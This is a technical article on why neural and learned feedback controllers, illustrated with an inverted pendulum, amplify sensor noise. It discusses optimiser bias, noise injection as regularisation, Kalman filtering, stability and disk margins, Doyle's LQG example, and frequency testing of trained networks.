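How quickly gradient descent learns the differences depends on how the designer presents the readings. Dividing every angle by its typical size has no important effect, because it raises the variance in all directions by the same factor. But if the designer gives the network the newest angle, the first difference and the second difference as separate inputs and scales each to a variance of one, as is common practice, the second difference is multiplied by more than 10,000. Gradient descent then learns it about as quickly as the angle, so a short training run no longer leaves it out.

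Many developers also replace plain gradient descent with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam or RMSProp. These adjust the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient can still produce a large step. Ma and colleagues analysed sign gradient descent, a simplified version of these methods that uses only the sign of each gradient. They trained linear models on three-dimensional data in which one direction had zero variance. Plain gradient descent left the weight in that direction at its small starting value. With sign gradient descent and with Adam, the weight grew while the useful weights were converging, and further training could not reverse that growth.

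In that example, sign gradient descent caused a modest increase, about 15 per cent, in the worst-case squared error from small perturbations. For a linear model that fits the exact data perfectly, this error is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which equals the square of the noise gain. The increase could be larger for a policy with many more low-variance directions, but the three-dimensional analysis doesn't establish how large.

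Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks. On seven image datasets, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, classified clean images about as well as those trained with Adam or RMSProp, but were more accurate when the images contained random noise or adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy under perturbation was 56 per cent for SGD, 45 per cent for Adam and 48 per cent for RMSProp. Noise confined to the lowest frequencies harmed all three about equally, and the differences came from noise at higher frequencies. These networks classify still images outside a feedback loop, so the figures do not predict how controllers would perform.

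### What carries over to deep networks

Part of the linear theory also holds exactly for networks with any number of layers. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the first layer's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so if the inputs never vary in some direction, the weights never change in that direction. They keep their random starting values there, which makes the trained network sensitive to a kind of input absent from training.

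*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a lower bound on that sensitivity for a classifier with one hidden layer. Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of directions in which the data never vary, and k/m the fraction of hidden units that are active. With standard starting weights, the network's slope in the unused directions is very likely to be at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with a probability that approaches 1 as ℓ grows. Starting with smaller weights reduces the slope proportionally. A penalty on squared weights also reduces it by shrinking the weights in those directions a little at every step.

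Ten readings of an undisturbed pendulum leave eight of the ten input directions unused. With half of the hidden units active, the formula gives a slope of about 0.45 per unit of scaled input. If the designer divides the angles by 0.02 and leaves the action unscaled, the noise gain is about 22. This is much less than the differencing contributes, so the starting weights add little noise in a small pendulum policy. They could matter more in a policy with more inputs, such as the crawling hand of Kazemipour and colleagues, which receives 160 recent joint angles.

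Melamed and colleagues' proof requires the data to lie in a flat subspace, and they leave curved sets of data as an open problem. A real robot's histories form a curved set because its equations of motion are nonlinear. The paper's experiments with deeper networks agreed with the theory.

The order in which a policy learns patterns in the data is less certain. In a linear policy, the variances of the readings stay fixed during training, so the differences that matter least are always learned last. A deep network's internal features change as it trains, which changes how fast it learns each pattern. It is reasonable to conjecture that a deep policy also learns a coarse speed estimate before a sharp, noisy one, and that early stopping therefore protects the policy. Neither the theory for linear models nor the results on image classifiers proves this for a recurrent policy trained with Adam.

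Whether slow learning in low-variance directions helps robustness depends on the task. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) finds that it makes classifiers less robust when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, so that the network needs the low-variance ones to tell them apart. Further training improves the boundary between the classes and makes it more robust, so the paper recommends second-order optimisers, which learn all directions at similar speeds. A classifier can gain robustness this way because a better boundary lies further from the data. The pendulum policy has no such boundary, and learning the second difference only adds large weights that amplify noise.

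### Sensor noise acts as a penalty on the weights

Adding sensor noise to the training inputs removes the ambiguity. Let the student's action be a weighted sum of the readings, w₁ × reading₁ + w₂ × reading₂ and so on. Add independent noise of standard deviation σ to each reading, and keep the target equal to the action that an expert with exact measurements would choose. The noise changes the student's action by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + …). It is unrelated to the exact readings and to the target, so the cross terms in the squared error average out to zero, leaving

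average squared loss with noise = average squared loss without noise + σ² × (sum of squared weights)

This is exact for any amount of noise. The sum of squared weights is the square of the noise gain, so the added term is the variance that sensor noise causes in the action. Training with noise is therefore ridge regression with a penalty of σ². Ali and colleagues established a correspondence between ridge regression and early stopping, so early stopping can also be interpreted in terms of noise. The 10,000 steps in the pendulum example act roughly like training with σ = 0.00035 radians.

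Very little noise is enough to change the result. In the three-reading example, learning the second difference lowers the squared loss on exact readings by 0.0019, but with σ = 0.001 radians it adds 3.0 to the penalty. The reduction in loss and the added penalty are equal at σ = 0.000025 radians, or about 0.0014 degrees.

The penalty can also weaken useful terms. In the same example with σ = 0.001 radians, the variance of the first difference is only slightly larger than σ². The best three-reading policy keeps only a little over half of its damping, because three readings don't reliably separate motion from noise. With ten readings, the variance in the corresponding direction is about 41 times as large, and the policy loses only about 2 per cent of its damping. A policy trained with noise therefore needs an observation history long enough to average out the noise.

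A random offset of standard deviation b, drawn once per episode and shared by all readings, adds a penalty of b² × (sum of the weights)². The two-reading policy's weights nearly cancel, so this penalty is small, and independent noise of the same size would produce one 1,625 times as large. Training with random offsets therefore does almost nothing to discourage differencing.

For neural networks, the equivalence is approximate. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that small, independent input noise adds a penalty equal to the noise variance times the average sum of squared slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The table of these slopes at one operating point is the network's Jacobian, which for a linear policy is the list of weights. The derivation also produces a term involving the network's curvature, but this term vanishes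 at the minimum, to the accuracy of the approximation, if the network is flexible enough to represent the average target for every input.

*Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates the result for modern networks. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, derived a related equivalence for networks with fixed random features and a trained output layer, though their derivation rests on a conjecture. In these networks, the noise acts as a weighted ridge penalty as the number of independent noise samples per training example becomes large. The number of samples matters because a network that repeatedly sees the same noisy copy of each example can partly memorise the noise.

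The approximation fails when the noise is large enough to move the input into a region where the network's slope is quite different. The penalty also applies only where there are training data, so a network can have small slopes along its training trajectories and large ones elsewhere.

### When the expert acts on noisy measurements

Noise in a recorded demonstration does not penalise large weights if the expert acted on the same noisy readings. If the expert was the two-reading policy, each sensor error appears in the recorded angle and, multiplied by −725, in the recorded action. A student with the expert's weights reproduces this response and has zero loss, while one with smaller weights has a higher loss. Minimising the loss therefore gives the student the expert's noise gain of 1,008.

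The noise even helps the student copy the expert faster, because it makes the readings vary in every direction, including those in which exact readings hardly vary. If the expert used a noisy second difference, gradient descent learns it in about 1,200 steps with σ = 0.001 radians, instead of nearly two million with exact readings.

If the expert instead has its own sensors, their errors affect the recorded actions, but the student cannot predict those errors from its own readings. A human demonstrator watching a robot arm would be an example, to the extent that errors in human vision are independent of errors in the arm's encoders. Bishop's analysis shows that a network trained on a squared loss averages out this kind of noise in the targets.

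The most favourable arrangement gives the expert exact measurements and the student noisy ones. *Provable imitation learning for control of instability in partially-observed Vlasov–Poisson equations* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) uses this arrangement to control a simulated plasma. The expert receives the full distribution of particle positions and velocities and computes an electric field that cancels the plasma's own. The student receives a history of density readings, with independent random noise, from a limited number of sensors and learns to predict the expert's field. Its best policy is the average of the expert's actions over all the plasma states that could have produced the noisy history.

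The student in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* follows the same principle, learning from a teacher while errors are added to the student's own joint positions. Data collected from an existing controller on a real machine usually do not follow it. Two datasets with equally noisy readings can therefore train controllers to respond to noise in opposite ways, depending on what the expert was measuring when it acted.

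### The best estimator depends on the noise it was designed for

The best estimator for a noise-free simulator is itself sensitive to noise, so training a flexible enough network to the optimum does not solve the problem. A precise example is the Kalman filter, the best linear state estimator for a linear system with known noise levels. It predicts the motion from a model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and the noise levels determine how strongly it corrects.

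Take a double integrator, a machine whose acceleration equals the action plus a random disturbance. This is the pendulum without gravity. Let the disturbance be white noise of intensity q, and let the position measurement contain white noise of intensity r. For measurements taken at intervals of h, r is approximately σ²h. Once the filter has settled, its bandwidth, the highest frequency that it follows well, is

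ω = (q/r)^(1/4)

in radians per second, and the variance of its speed error is √2 × q/ω. It corrects its position estimate at a rate of √2 × ω times the difference between measured and predicted position, and its speed estimate at a rate of ω² times that difference.

Suppose gusts would change the pendulum's speed by about 0.1 radians per second over one second, so q = 0.01. With σ = 0.001 radians and h = 0.01 seconds, r is 10⁻⁸ and the bandwidth is about 32 radians per second, or 5 Hz. The speed error is about 0.02 radians per second, a seventh of the noise from differencing two readings. As r falls towards zero, the bandwidth and both correction rates grow without limit, and in continuous time the optimal estimator becomes a pure differentiator.

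Sampling puts a limit on this. For exact readings at intervals of h, with random gusts at every instant, the best estimator becomes

new speed = 1.268 × latest difference − 0.268 × previous speed estimate

where the latest difference is already divided by h. Its noise gain is 2.10/h, which puts it between the two-reading and the second-order difference. At h = 0.01 seconds this is 210 per second.

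### The cost of training with the wrong noise level

Many simulators include some sensor noise, but less than the real machine has. Suppose that a filter is optimal for a noise intensity r, and the real intensity is k times as large. In the double integrator, the optimal filter's speed-error variance has two parts. Three quarters comes from disturbances that the filter has not yet followed, and one quarter from sensor noise. Without retuning, the first part stays the same and the second grows in proportion to k, so the variance rises by a factor of

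(3 + k)/4

A filter retuned for the real noise would have a lower bandwidth, and its variance would rise only by a factor of k^(1/4). At k = 100, where σ is ten times as large, the variance rises by a factor of 25.8 without retuning and 3.2 with it. The formula also holds when a controller acts on the estimate, if the filter receives the actions as input and uses the correct model.

Training with too much noise increases the error less than training with too little. If the real noise intensity is a hundredth of the training value, the variance is about 2.4 times that of a retuned filter, because the filter is slower than it needs to be. If the real intensity is a hundred times the training value, the ratio is about 8.1. In continuous time, this ratio grows without limit as the training noise approaches zero. These ratios are for speed error in a double integrator and are not estimates for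 a walking robot.

### What this implies for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning policy learns from a reward instead of an expert's actions, but the reward also leaves its response to sensor noise undetermined. In a noise-free simulator, two policies that give the same action for every exact history produce the same motion, so any reward computed from motion and actions is the same for both. This includes the penalty on rapid changes of action that many designers add to protect motors. The third policy in the first table has a noise gain of 3,247 but still produces smooth actions from smooth readings.

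Some rewards leave still more undetermined. Xu and Tran's reward gives the full score to every policy that keeps the cart and pole within fixed limits, so even a noticeable lag in the speed estimate doesn't lower the score. The starting weights, the input scaling and the optimiser then strongly influence the noise gain. A reward that measures performance more finely gives higher scores to faster estimates, and training brings the policy closer to the Kalman filter for r = 0.

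Random pushes and random variations in the actions do not correct this, because they correspond to a larger q. The optimal bandwidth rises with q, so training with strong pushes and exact sensors further favors a policy that responds quickly to every change in its readings. Sensor noise lowers the optimal bandwidth, and the ratio of q to the sensor noise determines how quickly the estimate should respond.

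A recurrent network has to store this tradeoff in its weights. For a linear machine with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, Leeftink and colleagues show that the memory update of an optimal recurrent policy contains the Kalman gain, the factor by which the filter multiplies its corrections. An optimal policy trained at one noise level therefore has the gain for that level built into its memory update. Unless training included a range of noise levels, it did not reward the policy for adjusting the gain when the sensor gets worse.

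Trained networks may fall well short of this optimum. In a nonlinear stabilisation task, Leeftink and colleagues found that most networks trained on reward alone did not develop the memory structure that their theory describes. Imperfect training can leave a policy with a speed estimate that is slower and less noisy than the optimum's, or with large weights that serve no purpose. The policy's score in a noise-free simulator cannot show which has happened.

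## What stability margins measure and what they miss about noise

Engineers usually judge a feedback controller by its stability margins as well as its performance in simulation. Stability margins measure how far the real machine can differ from the model before the feedback loop becomes unstable. For a linear policy such as the pendulum's, engineers can calculate them exactly with a little algebra. But the margins don't measure how the controller responds to sensor noise, which can make it shake a motor violently even when its margins are excellent. Filtering the noise optimally doesn't ensure good margins either, and a controller that does so can have almost none.

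### Around the loop

As before, P is the machine's response and C is the controller's, so the angle is P × action and the action is −C × measured angle. Both are complex numbers that depend on frequency. The size of each is a gain, and its angle is a shift in phase. For the pendulum with exact speed, at a frequency of ω radians per second,

P = −1/(ω² + 9.8)

C = 25 + 7jω

where j is the square root of −1. The product PC is the loop transfer function. It describes what happens to a signal that travels once around the loop, from angle to action and back to angle. Two more functions follow from it:

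S = 1/(1 + PC)

CS = C/(1 + PC)

Feedback reduces the effect of a disturbance at frequencies where the size of the sensitivity function, S, is below 1 and amplifies it where the size is above 1. *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on PID control, also shows that if the machine's response differs from the model by 1 per cent, the loop's response to a command changes by S per cent.

CS is the closed-loop response from sensor noise to action that appeared earlier. *Controller Design* points out that most control papers plot only how the machine responds to a new target. That curve shows little about the effect of noise, so CS is easy to overlook.

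### Gain, phase, delay and disk margins

If PC equals −1 at some frequency, a signal at that frequency returns unchanged after going around the loop, so an oscillation sustains itself. The stability margins measure how much PC would have to change for this to happen.

The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can be multiplied, with its phase unchanged, while the loop stays stable. Multiplying both weights of the designer's rule by k leaves a net spring of 25k − 9.8, which pulls the pendulum upright only if k is above 0.39, so that is the lower limit. There is no upper limit if the controller acts continuously, but if it updates the action every 0.01 seconds, the limit is about 29.

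The phase margin is the extra phase lag that would make the loop unstable, with the gain unchanged. It is measured at the crossover frequency, where PC has a magnitude of 1. For the pendulum, the crossover frequency is about 6.5 radians per second, or 1 Hz, and the phase margin is about 61 degrees. A delay produces a lag proportional to frequency, so dividing the phase margin in radians by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin, 1.07/6.5, or about 0.16 seconds.

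These are comfortable margins. *Controller Design* gives phase margins of 30 to 60 degrees and gain margins of 2 to 5 as reasonable, and aircraft are typically required to have a phase margin of 45 degrees and to remain stable if the gain is doubled or halved.

Real machines differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time, which neither margin covers. The disk margin does. As Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define its symmetric version, the loop is multiplied by a complex factor

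f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2)

where δ can be any complex number smaller in size than α. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every such factor. It equals 1 divided by the largest size of S − ½ at any frequency. A disk margin of α guarantees stability for any gain change between

(2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α)

and for any phase change of up to 2 × arctan(α/2). The pendulum with exact speed has an α of 0.87, which guarantees a gain range of 0.40 to 2.5 and a phase margin of 47 degrees.

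A loop that tolerates a change in gain or phase alone can be destabilised by smaller changes in both. In one example from Seiler and colleagues, the loop tolerates either a gain increase by a factor of 3.6 or 29 degrees of lag alone, but a 23 per cent gain increase combined with 23 degrees of lag destabilises it. In their extreme case, a loop has a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain range of 0.2 to 2.1, but a small combined change makes it unstable.

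Seiler and colleagues warn that an automatic optimiser searching over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile. They note that controllers designed by hand from graphs were usually too simple to have this problem. Their warning is about computer-aided design in general, but training a policy is the same kind of search. Methods that certify disk margins for neural networks, described in a later section, address this problem.

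### Good margins with a noisy action

Replacing exact speed with the ten-reading line fit lowers the pendulum's phase margin from 61 to about 49 degrees because the fit adds delay. Holding each action constant for 0.01 seconds lowers it by another 2 degrees. The table accounts for this hold and compares three policies that differ only in how many readings they use to estimate speed.

| Readings used for speed | Gain range | Phase margin | Disk margin α | Largest size of S | Noise gain of the policy |
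|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 to 28 | 58° | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1,008 |
| 10 | 0.39 to 5.0 | 47° | 0.87 | 1.5 | 92 |
| 20 | 0.39 to 2.3 | 30° | 0.48 | 2.4 | 43 |

The two-reading policy has the widest gain range and the largest phase margin, but it is also by far the noisiest. Its disk margin is almost the same as that of the ten-reading policy, which passes one-eleventh as much noise to the motor. An engineer comparing only the margins of these policies would have no reason to avoid the two-reading policy, although it passes noise at 50 Hz to the action with a gain of 1,425.

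The margins do not reflect this noise because they depend on how close PC comes to −1. At 25 Hz the two-reading policy has a gain of about 1,000, but the pendulum responds so little at that frequency that the magnitude of PC is only about 0.04. PC is therefore far from −1, even though almost all of the policy's gain reaches the action. The margins measure how well the loop tolerates errors in the model, so assessing how strongly it responds to sensor noise requires CS.

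Åström's slides in *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) list two separate problems among the drawbacks of feedback: it can cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system.

In a linear loop, the noise level does not affect stability. The loop's motion is the sum of its motion without noise and its response to the noise alone. If the loop is stable, the first part dies away and the second keeps a fixed variance. Doubling σ doubles the roughness of the action, which may overheat the pendulum's motor, but in the linear model the pendulum stays up. A real motor has a maximum torque, and when noise drives it to that limit, the loop is no longer linear. A later section shows how noise can then cause instability.

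### Bode's limit on unstable machines

The largest size of S in the table rises as the noise gain falls, and a theorem by Hendrik Bode explains why. For a machine that is stable by itself, the average of the logarithm of |S| over all frequencies is zero, so reducing the effect of disturbances at some frequencies must increase it at others. For an unstable machine the total is positive. If the machine has one unstable motion that grows at a rate p, then

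∫ ln|S| dω = π × p

provided that PC falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequency. The pendulum falls at a rate of √9.8, or 3.13 per second, so the total is 9.8. The same total applies to the sampled pendulum up to 50 Hz. The two-reading policy spreads the amplification thinly over that whole range, so |S| never exceeds 1.07. A policy that filters out high frequencies has to fit the same total into a narrower band, which brings PC closer to −1.

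Gunter Stein used this integral to explain why engineers could not give the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, the phase margin that military rules required. He assumed that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays level until Ωₐ, the highest frequency at which feedback still works as intended, and equals 1 beyond it. The largest size of S is then

exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

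For the pendulum with Ω₁ = 1 radian per second, this gives 1.3 if feedback works up to 40 radians per second and 3.0 if a heavy filter limits it to 10. A value of 3.0 guarantees a phase margin of only about 19 degrees.

The formula is a rough guide. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer tested it on detailed models of the X-29 and of NASA's quiet supersonic X-59. The X-59's worst unstable motion grows at about 3.1 per second, nearly the same rate as the pendulum's. Estimating Ωₐ from the hardware alone made the X-59 look more robust than its models were. On the X-29, Ωₐ depended on the control law as well as the hardware. Grauer concludes that the integral gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits, and prefers computing the margins directly.

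The pendulum's instability also limits how far an engineer can reduce noise by lowering the controller's gain. *Controller Design* recommends a crossover frequency more than twice the growth rate of the unstable motion. For the pendulum, twice the growth rate is 6.3 radians per second, and the designer's controller has its crossover at 6.5.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

Filtering can also produce a loop far more fragile than any in the table, even when the filter is optimal for the noise. The standard way to optimise a controller for noise is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. For a linear machine with known Gaussian disturbances and sensor noise, it minimises the average of a quadratic cost on deviations and actions. The solution is a Kalman filter, whose speed of response depends on the noise levels, followed by linear feedback from its estimates.

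When the controller has exact measurements of every state and needs no filter, optimal feedback guarantees a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. The system also remains stable if the feedback gain is halved or increased without limit.

Adding an estimator removes the guarantee, although the effect can be mild. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) reports the margins of an aircraft controller with and without an observer that estimates disturbances. The loop through the yaw-rate measurement tolerated any increase in gain without the observer, but only an increase of up to 32 decibels, a factor of about 40, with it.

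In 1978 John Doyle showed that the effect can also be as severe as one likes. His machine has a measured position and a second, hidden state:

rate of change of position = position + hidden state + disturbance

rate of change of hidden state = hidden state + action + disturbance

The same random disturbance enters both equations. The cost function penalises the square of the action and the square of the sum of the position and the hidden state. This sum is the speed of the position apart from the disturbance. A heavy penalty on speed produces a controller that stops the position from moving quickly but only weakly drives it back to zero. With a penalty weight of 1,000, the optimal feedback takes about 32 seconds to remove most of an offset. The optimal filter corrects one part of its estimation error just as slowly when the disturbance is 1,000 times as intense as the sensor noise.

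Such slow corrections leave the loop on the edge of instability. Let q be the penalty weight and w the ratio of the disturbance intensity to that of the sensor noise. If the real machine's gain is m times the value in the model, the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/((2 + √(4 + q)) × (2 + √(4 + w)))

With q and w both at 1,000, a 0.09 per cent increase in gain makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and w shrink this margin towards zero. Even when both are close to zero, the gain can rise by at most 6.25 per cent before the loop becomes unstable.

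The controller minimises its cost function perfectly when the model is exact. The cost function does not account for a machine with a slightly different gain, so minimising it does not ensure that the controller can tolerate one.

### Training finds the same weakness

A reinforcement-learning policy that maximises the same objective should have the same weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a version of Doyle's machine that updates every 0.1 seconds. The optimal LQG controller for this version is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the model's, and its phase margin is 0.070 degrees, so a real machine would exceed those limits almost at once.

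They then searched for a policy without giving the search an explicit model. The policy had four parameters, enough to represent the optimal controller exactly, and its reward was the negative of the LQG cost. The search started from 30,000 random settings and took 100 gradient steps from each. The best policy's cost was within 8.3 per cent of the optimum. Its gain range was 0.9633 to 1.0109 and its phase margin was 0.331 degrees.

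The learned policy was therefore slightly more robust than the optimal one, but still useless on a real machine. It also works by differencing two successive readings, with weights of about −20 and +23, and gives much smaller weights to older readings.

In this machine a steady action of 1 holds the position at 1, so a controller whose weights add up to exactly +1 would leave the position balanced wherever it was. The optimal controller's weights add up to about 0.999. Increasing the gain by 0.1% takes the sum past 1, and the position drifts away.

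Training in this example included sensor noise at the correct level, so the fragility did not come from a lack of noise. Adding realistic sensor noise to a simulator trains a policy to give its readings appropriate weight, but does not train it to handle differences between the machine and the model.

Venkataraman and Seiler considered two ways to make training allow for such differences. One is to increase the process noise, the random disturbances acting on the machine, but in Doyle's example this shrinks the margins further. Disturbances enter the loop from outside, so they don't reproduce the effect of an error in the machine's gain, which changes the loop itself.

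Venkataraman and Seiler had more success with random changes to the gain. During training, they multiplied the action by 1 + δ before it reached the machine, drawing δ from between −b and b. They tried values of b from 0 to 0.4 and repeated the training 20 times at each. Both the disk margin and the LQG cost increased with b, so b sets the balance between robustness and performance. Lowering the penalty on deviations relative to the penalty on actions also enlarged the margins, but they warn that adjusting a reward for robustness can be difficult or counter-intuitive in more complex problems.

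Venkataraman and Seiler's second example is a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow whole-body motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10. They report the disk margin α as a gain factor, (2 + α)/(2 − α). For the optimal LQG controller this factor was 1.0091, so a gain change of about 1 per cent could destabilise the loop.

This time the learned policies had a simpler structure that could not reproduce the optimal controller. Twenty-five training runs gave costs of 0.0075 to 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. The gain factors ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, which means that policies with broadly similar costs tolerated gain increases of anywhere from about 1 to 31 per cent. Optimising the cost did not favour the more robust policies. Random gain changes during training again enlarged the margins and raised the cost.

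### How far the result extends

The experiments were small, using simulated machines and linear policies with at most six adjustable parameters. The search used the exact average reward and its gradient, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning estimates both from a limited number of trials. Venkataraman and Seiler leave it to future work to explain theoretically why random gain changes help. No independent group appears to have repeated the training experiment.

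The underlying claim does not depend on replication, because Doyle's result is a mathematical proof and LQG control is a special case of the problem that reinforcement learning solves. A training method that finds the optimal controller in Doyle's example must therefore produce a controller with tiny margins. The aircraft example shows that a slightly suboptimal policy can have considerably better margins, so the proof does not predict the margins of a typical trained network.

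*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) helps show what Doyle's result leaves open by proving that an LQG controller designed from an estimated model stabilises the real machine if the estimation errors are small enough. How small they must be depends on the machine and controller. Every stable LQG loop therefore tolerates some error, but no single tolerance holds for all of them, so an engineer or anyone training a policy has to check each case.

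### Recovering the margins at the price of noise

Loop transfer recovery is the classical way to restore an LQG controller's stability margins. The designer pretends that an extra random disturbance enters the machine at the same point as the action, and designs the Kalman filter for this larger disturbance, which makes the filter faster. As the fictitious disturbance grows, the loop transfer function approaches that of the controller with exact states, and the good margins return. The method works in this simple form for machines such as the pendulum, which have no delay and do not initially move the wrong way when pushed. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) develops the method for systems with a single input and output.

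The drawback of recovery is easy to calculate for the pendulum. In the next table, the controller keeps the designer's weights of −25 and −7 but applies them to a Kalman filter's estimates of angle and speed. Each filter is designed for a sensor with σ = 0.001 radians and readings every 0.01 seconds. The filters differ only in the assumed gust strength, given as the typical change in speed over one second. The calculations treat the filter as continuous and leave out the hold.

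| Assumed gusts (rad/s) | Gain range | Phase margin | Noise gain, loop closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 to 3.2 | 28° | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 to 7.4 | 45° | 87 |
| 1 | 0.42 to 21 | 55° | 440 |

With the strongest assumed gusts, the margins approach those of the controller that is given the exact speed, but the noise gain is 20 times as high as with the weakest gusts. In the limit of a pure differentiator, the phase margin is 61 degrees and the noise gain is unbounded in continuous time. For the pendulum, loop transfer recovery removes the filtering that kept noise out of the action.

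This only appears to contradict Venkataraman and Seiler's finding that more process noise shrinks the margins, because the disturbance enters the two systems differently. In the pendulum it enters with the action, so a filter designed for strong disturbances has to estimate speed quickly from the readings. In Doyle's example it pushes the position and the hidden state equally and at the same time. When the measured position jumps, a filter designed for this disturbance changes its estimate of the hidden state too, and leaves the slow error uncorrected. Making the assumed disturbance enter only with the action, and then increasing it, restores the margins in Doyle's example as well.

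Random pushes during training with exact sensors favour fast speed estimates that amplify noise (see the previous section). The pendulum's filters suggest that these pushes also increase the policy's stability margin if they enter at the same point as the actions. Randomly changing the machine's gain is a more direct way to train for robustness, but its effect on noise is less clear, because Venkataraman and Seiler measured the disk margin and the total cost and did not report how strongly sensor noise appeared in the action.

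## Frequency analysis of a trained network and where it fails

The margins and noise gains in the previous section come from controllers with one fixed weight for each reading. A neural network's response to one reading instead depends on the other readings and, if the network is recurrent, on its memory. Engineers can still obtain a frequency response by computing the network's slopes at one operating point or by feeding a sine wave into the running loop and measuring the result. Both methods treat the network as linear near the tested condition. Sensor noise can move the network well away from that condition, and if the motor has limited strength, noise can topple a pendulum even if its measured margins were excellent.

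### Filter weights from the Jacobian

Suppose a network balances the pendulum from its last H angle readings. When the pendulum stands upright and at rest, every reading is zero. A small change in the readings then changes the action by

w₀ × change in newest reading + w₁ × change in previous reading + …

where the weights w are the entries of the network's Jacobian, its slopes with respect to each reading. Training software already computes slopes, so obtaining them takes little extra work. For the two-reading policy they are simply −725 and 700.

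The slopes act as the weights of a linear filter, whose response at frequency f is

w₀ + w₁e^(−j2πfh) + w₂e^(−j4πfh) + …

Reversing the sign gives the controller's response C. Multiplying C by the pendulum's response P gives the loop transfer function, which determines the gain, phase and disk margins as before. The slopes also give the noise gain, as long as the noise is small enough that the slopes stay constant.

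A recurrent network needs one more step, because old readings affect the action through the memory. Its two rules are

next memory = g(memory, reading)

action = k(memory, reading)

The engineer finds a memory value that stays the same while the reading stays at zero, then computes four slopes there. A is the slope of the next memory with respect to the current memory, and B is its slope with respect to the reading. K is the slope of the action with respect to the memory, and D is its slope with respect to the reading. The filter weights, starting with the one for the newest reading, are D, KB, KAB, KA²B and so on. With many memory cells, A, B and K become tables of slopes, but the formula is the same.

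The one-cell network that stores each reading for one step has A = 0, B = 1, K = 700 and D = −725. These values reproduce the weights −725 and 700, followed by zeros. If A were 0.9, each reading would affect the actions for dozens of steps.

### A sine wave in the running loop

A sine-wave test needs no access to the network's internals. The engineer adds a small sine wave to a signal, waits for the loop to settle into a regular oscillation, and compares the part of the output at the same frequency with the input. The ratio of their sizes is the gain, and the shift between them is the phase. For a nonlinear element, this ratio is called the describing function. *Sinusoidal-Input Describing Function (DF)*, a textbook chapter, defines it for an input of a particular amplitude as well as frequency.

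An engineer has to add the sine wave while the controller is balancing the pendulum, because the pendulum would fall with the feedback switched off. If the wave is added at the sensor, dividing the action by the added wave gives the noise-to-action response CS, apart from its sign. Dividing the action by the complete reading, which also includes the pendulum's motion, gives C.

### A network cloned from a levitation controller

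*End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann, 2025) describes a sine-wave test on a real machine. The system floats a 155-millimetre plate carrying permanent magnets above a tile with 24 coils and 50 magnetic (Hall) sensors. Fixed magnetic fields cannot hold the plate steady, so it needs constant correction, like the pendulum. The manufacturer's controller updates the coil currents 4,000 times a second.

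Hartmann and colleagues trained a recurrent network to copy that controller. The network has four layers of 256 memory cells and converts raw sensor readings and a target pose (position and orientation) directly into coil commands. The training data came from 11,000 recorded lift-offs, about 4.6 hours of operation. Ordinary cloning failed because small errors accumulated until the plate was in positions the recordings did not cover. The group therefore moved the target away from its planned path and suddenly back during the recordings, so that the data included the original controller's recoveries. They tried three strengths of weight penalty, and only the middle one produced a network that reliably followed new motions.

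They then moved the target back and forth along one axis at a time, with an amplitude of 0.5 millimetres or 0.5 degrees and at frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz. Below 1 Hz, the original and the clone both followed with little lag. At higher frequencies, the original generally lagged less and amplified the motion less, particularly in rotation about the vertical axis. With a second network correcting its steady errors, the clone did better in some cases, such as vertical motion up to 5 Hz. The clone also reproduced dips in the original's response along one horizontal axis, although its training data contained no sine waves. Neither controller lost the plate at any frequency.

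This is good evidence that a cloned network can inherit an industrial controller's response at low frequencies, but weak evidence about sensor noise. The test measured the response from target to estimated pose, whereas noise enters at the sensors and affects the coil currents. Readings at 4,000 per second can represent frequencies up to 2,000 Hz, and the test stopped at about 1 per cent of that, far below the frequencies at which differencing amplifies noise most. The test amplitude was also more than 80 times the typical noise in the estimated position, 0.006 millimetres, so the test did not measure how the network responds to signals as small as the noise.

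The clone also does not show the effect of training without noise, because its training recordings included sensor noise. The readings range from about −2,000 to 2,000 units, with a random error of 4 units. The original controller acted on the same noisy readings, so learning to copy its response to noise lowered the clone's training loss, as in the earlier example of a noisy expert.

### Slopes change with the operating point

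Many networks end in a function that keeps the action within the motor's range. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With a range of ±2 rad/s², the designer's rule becomes

action = −2 × tanh((25 × angle + 7 × angular speed)/2)

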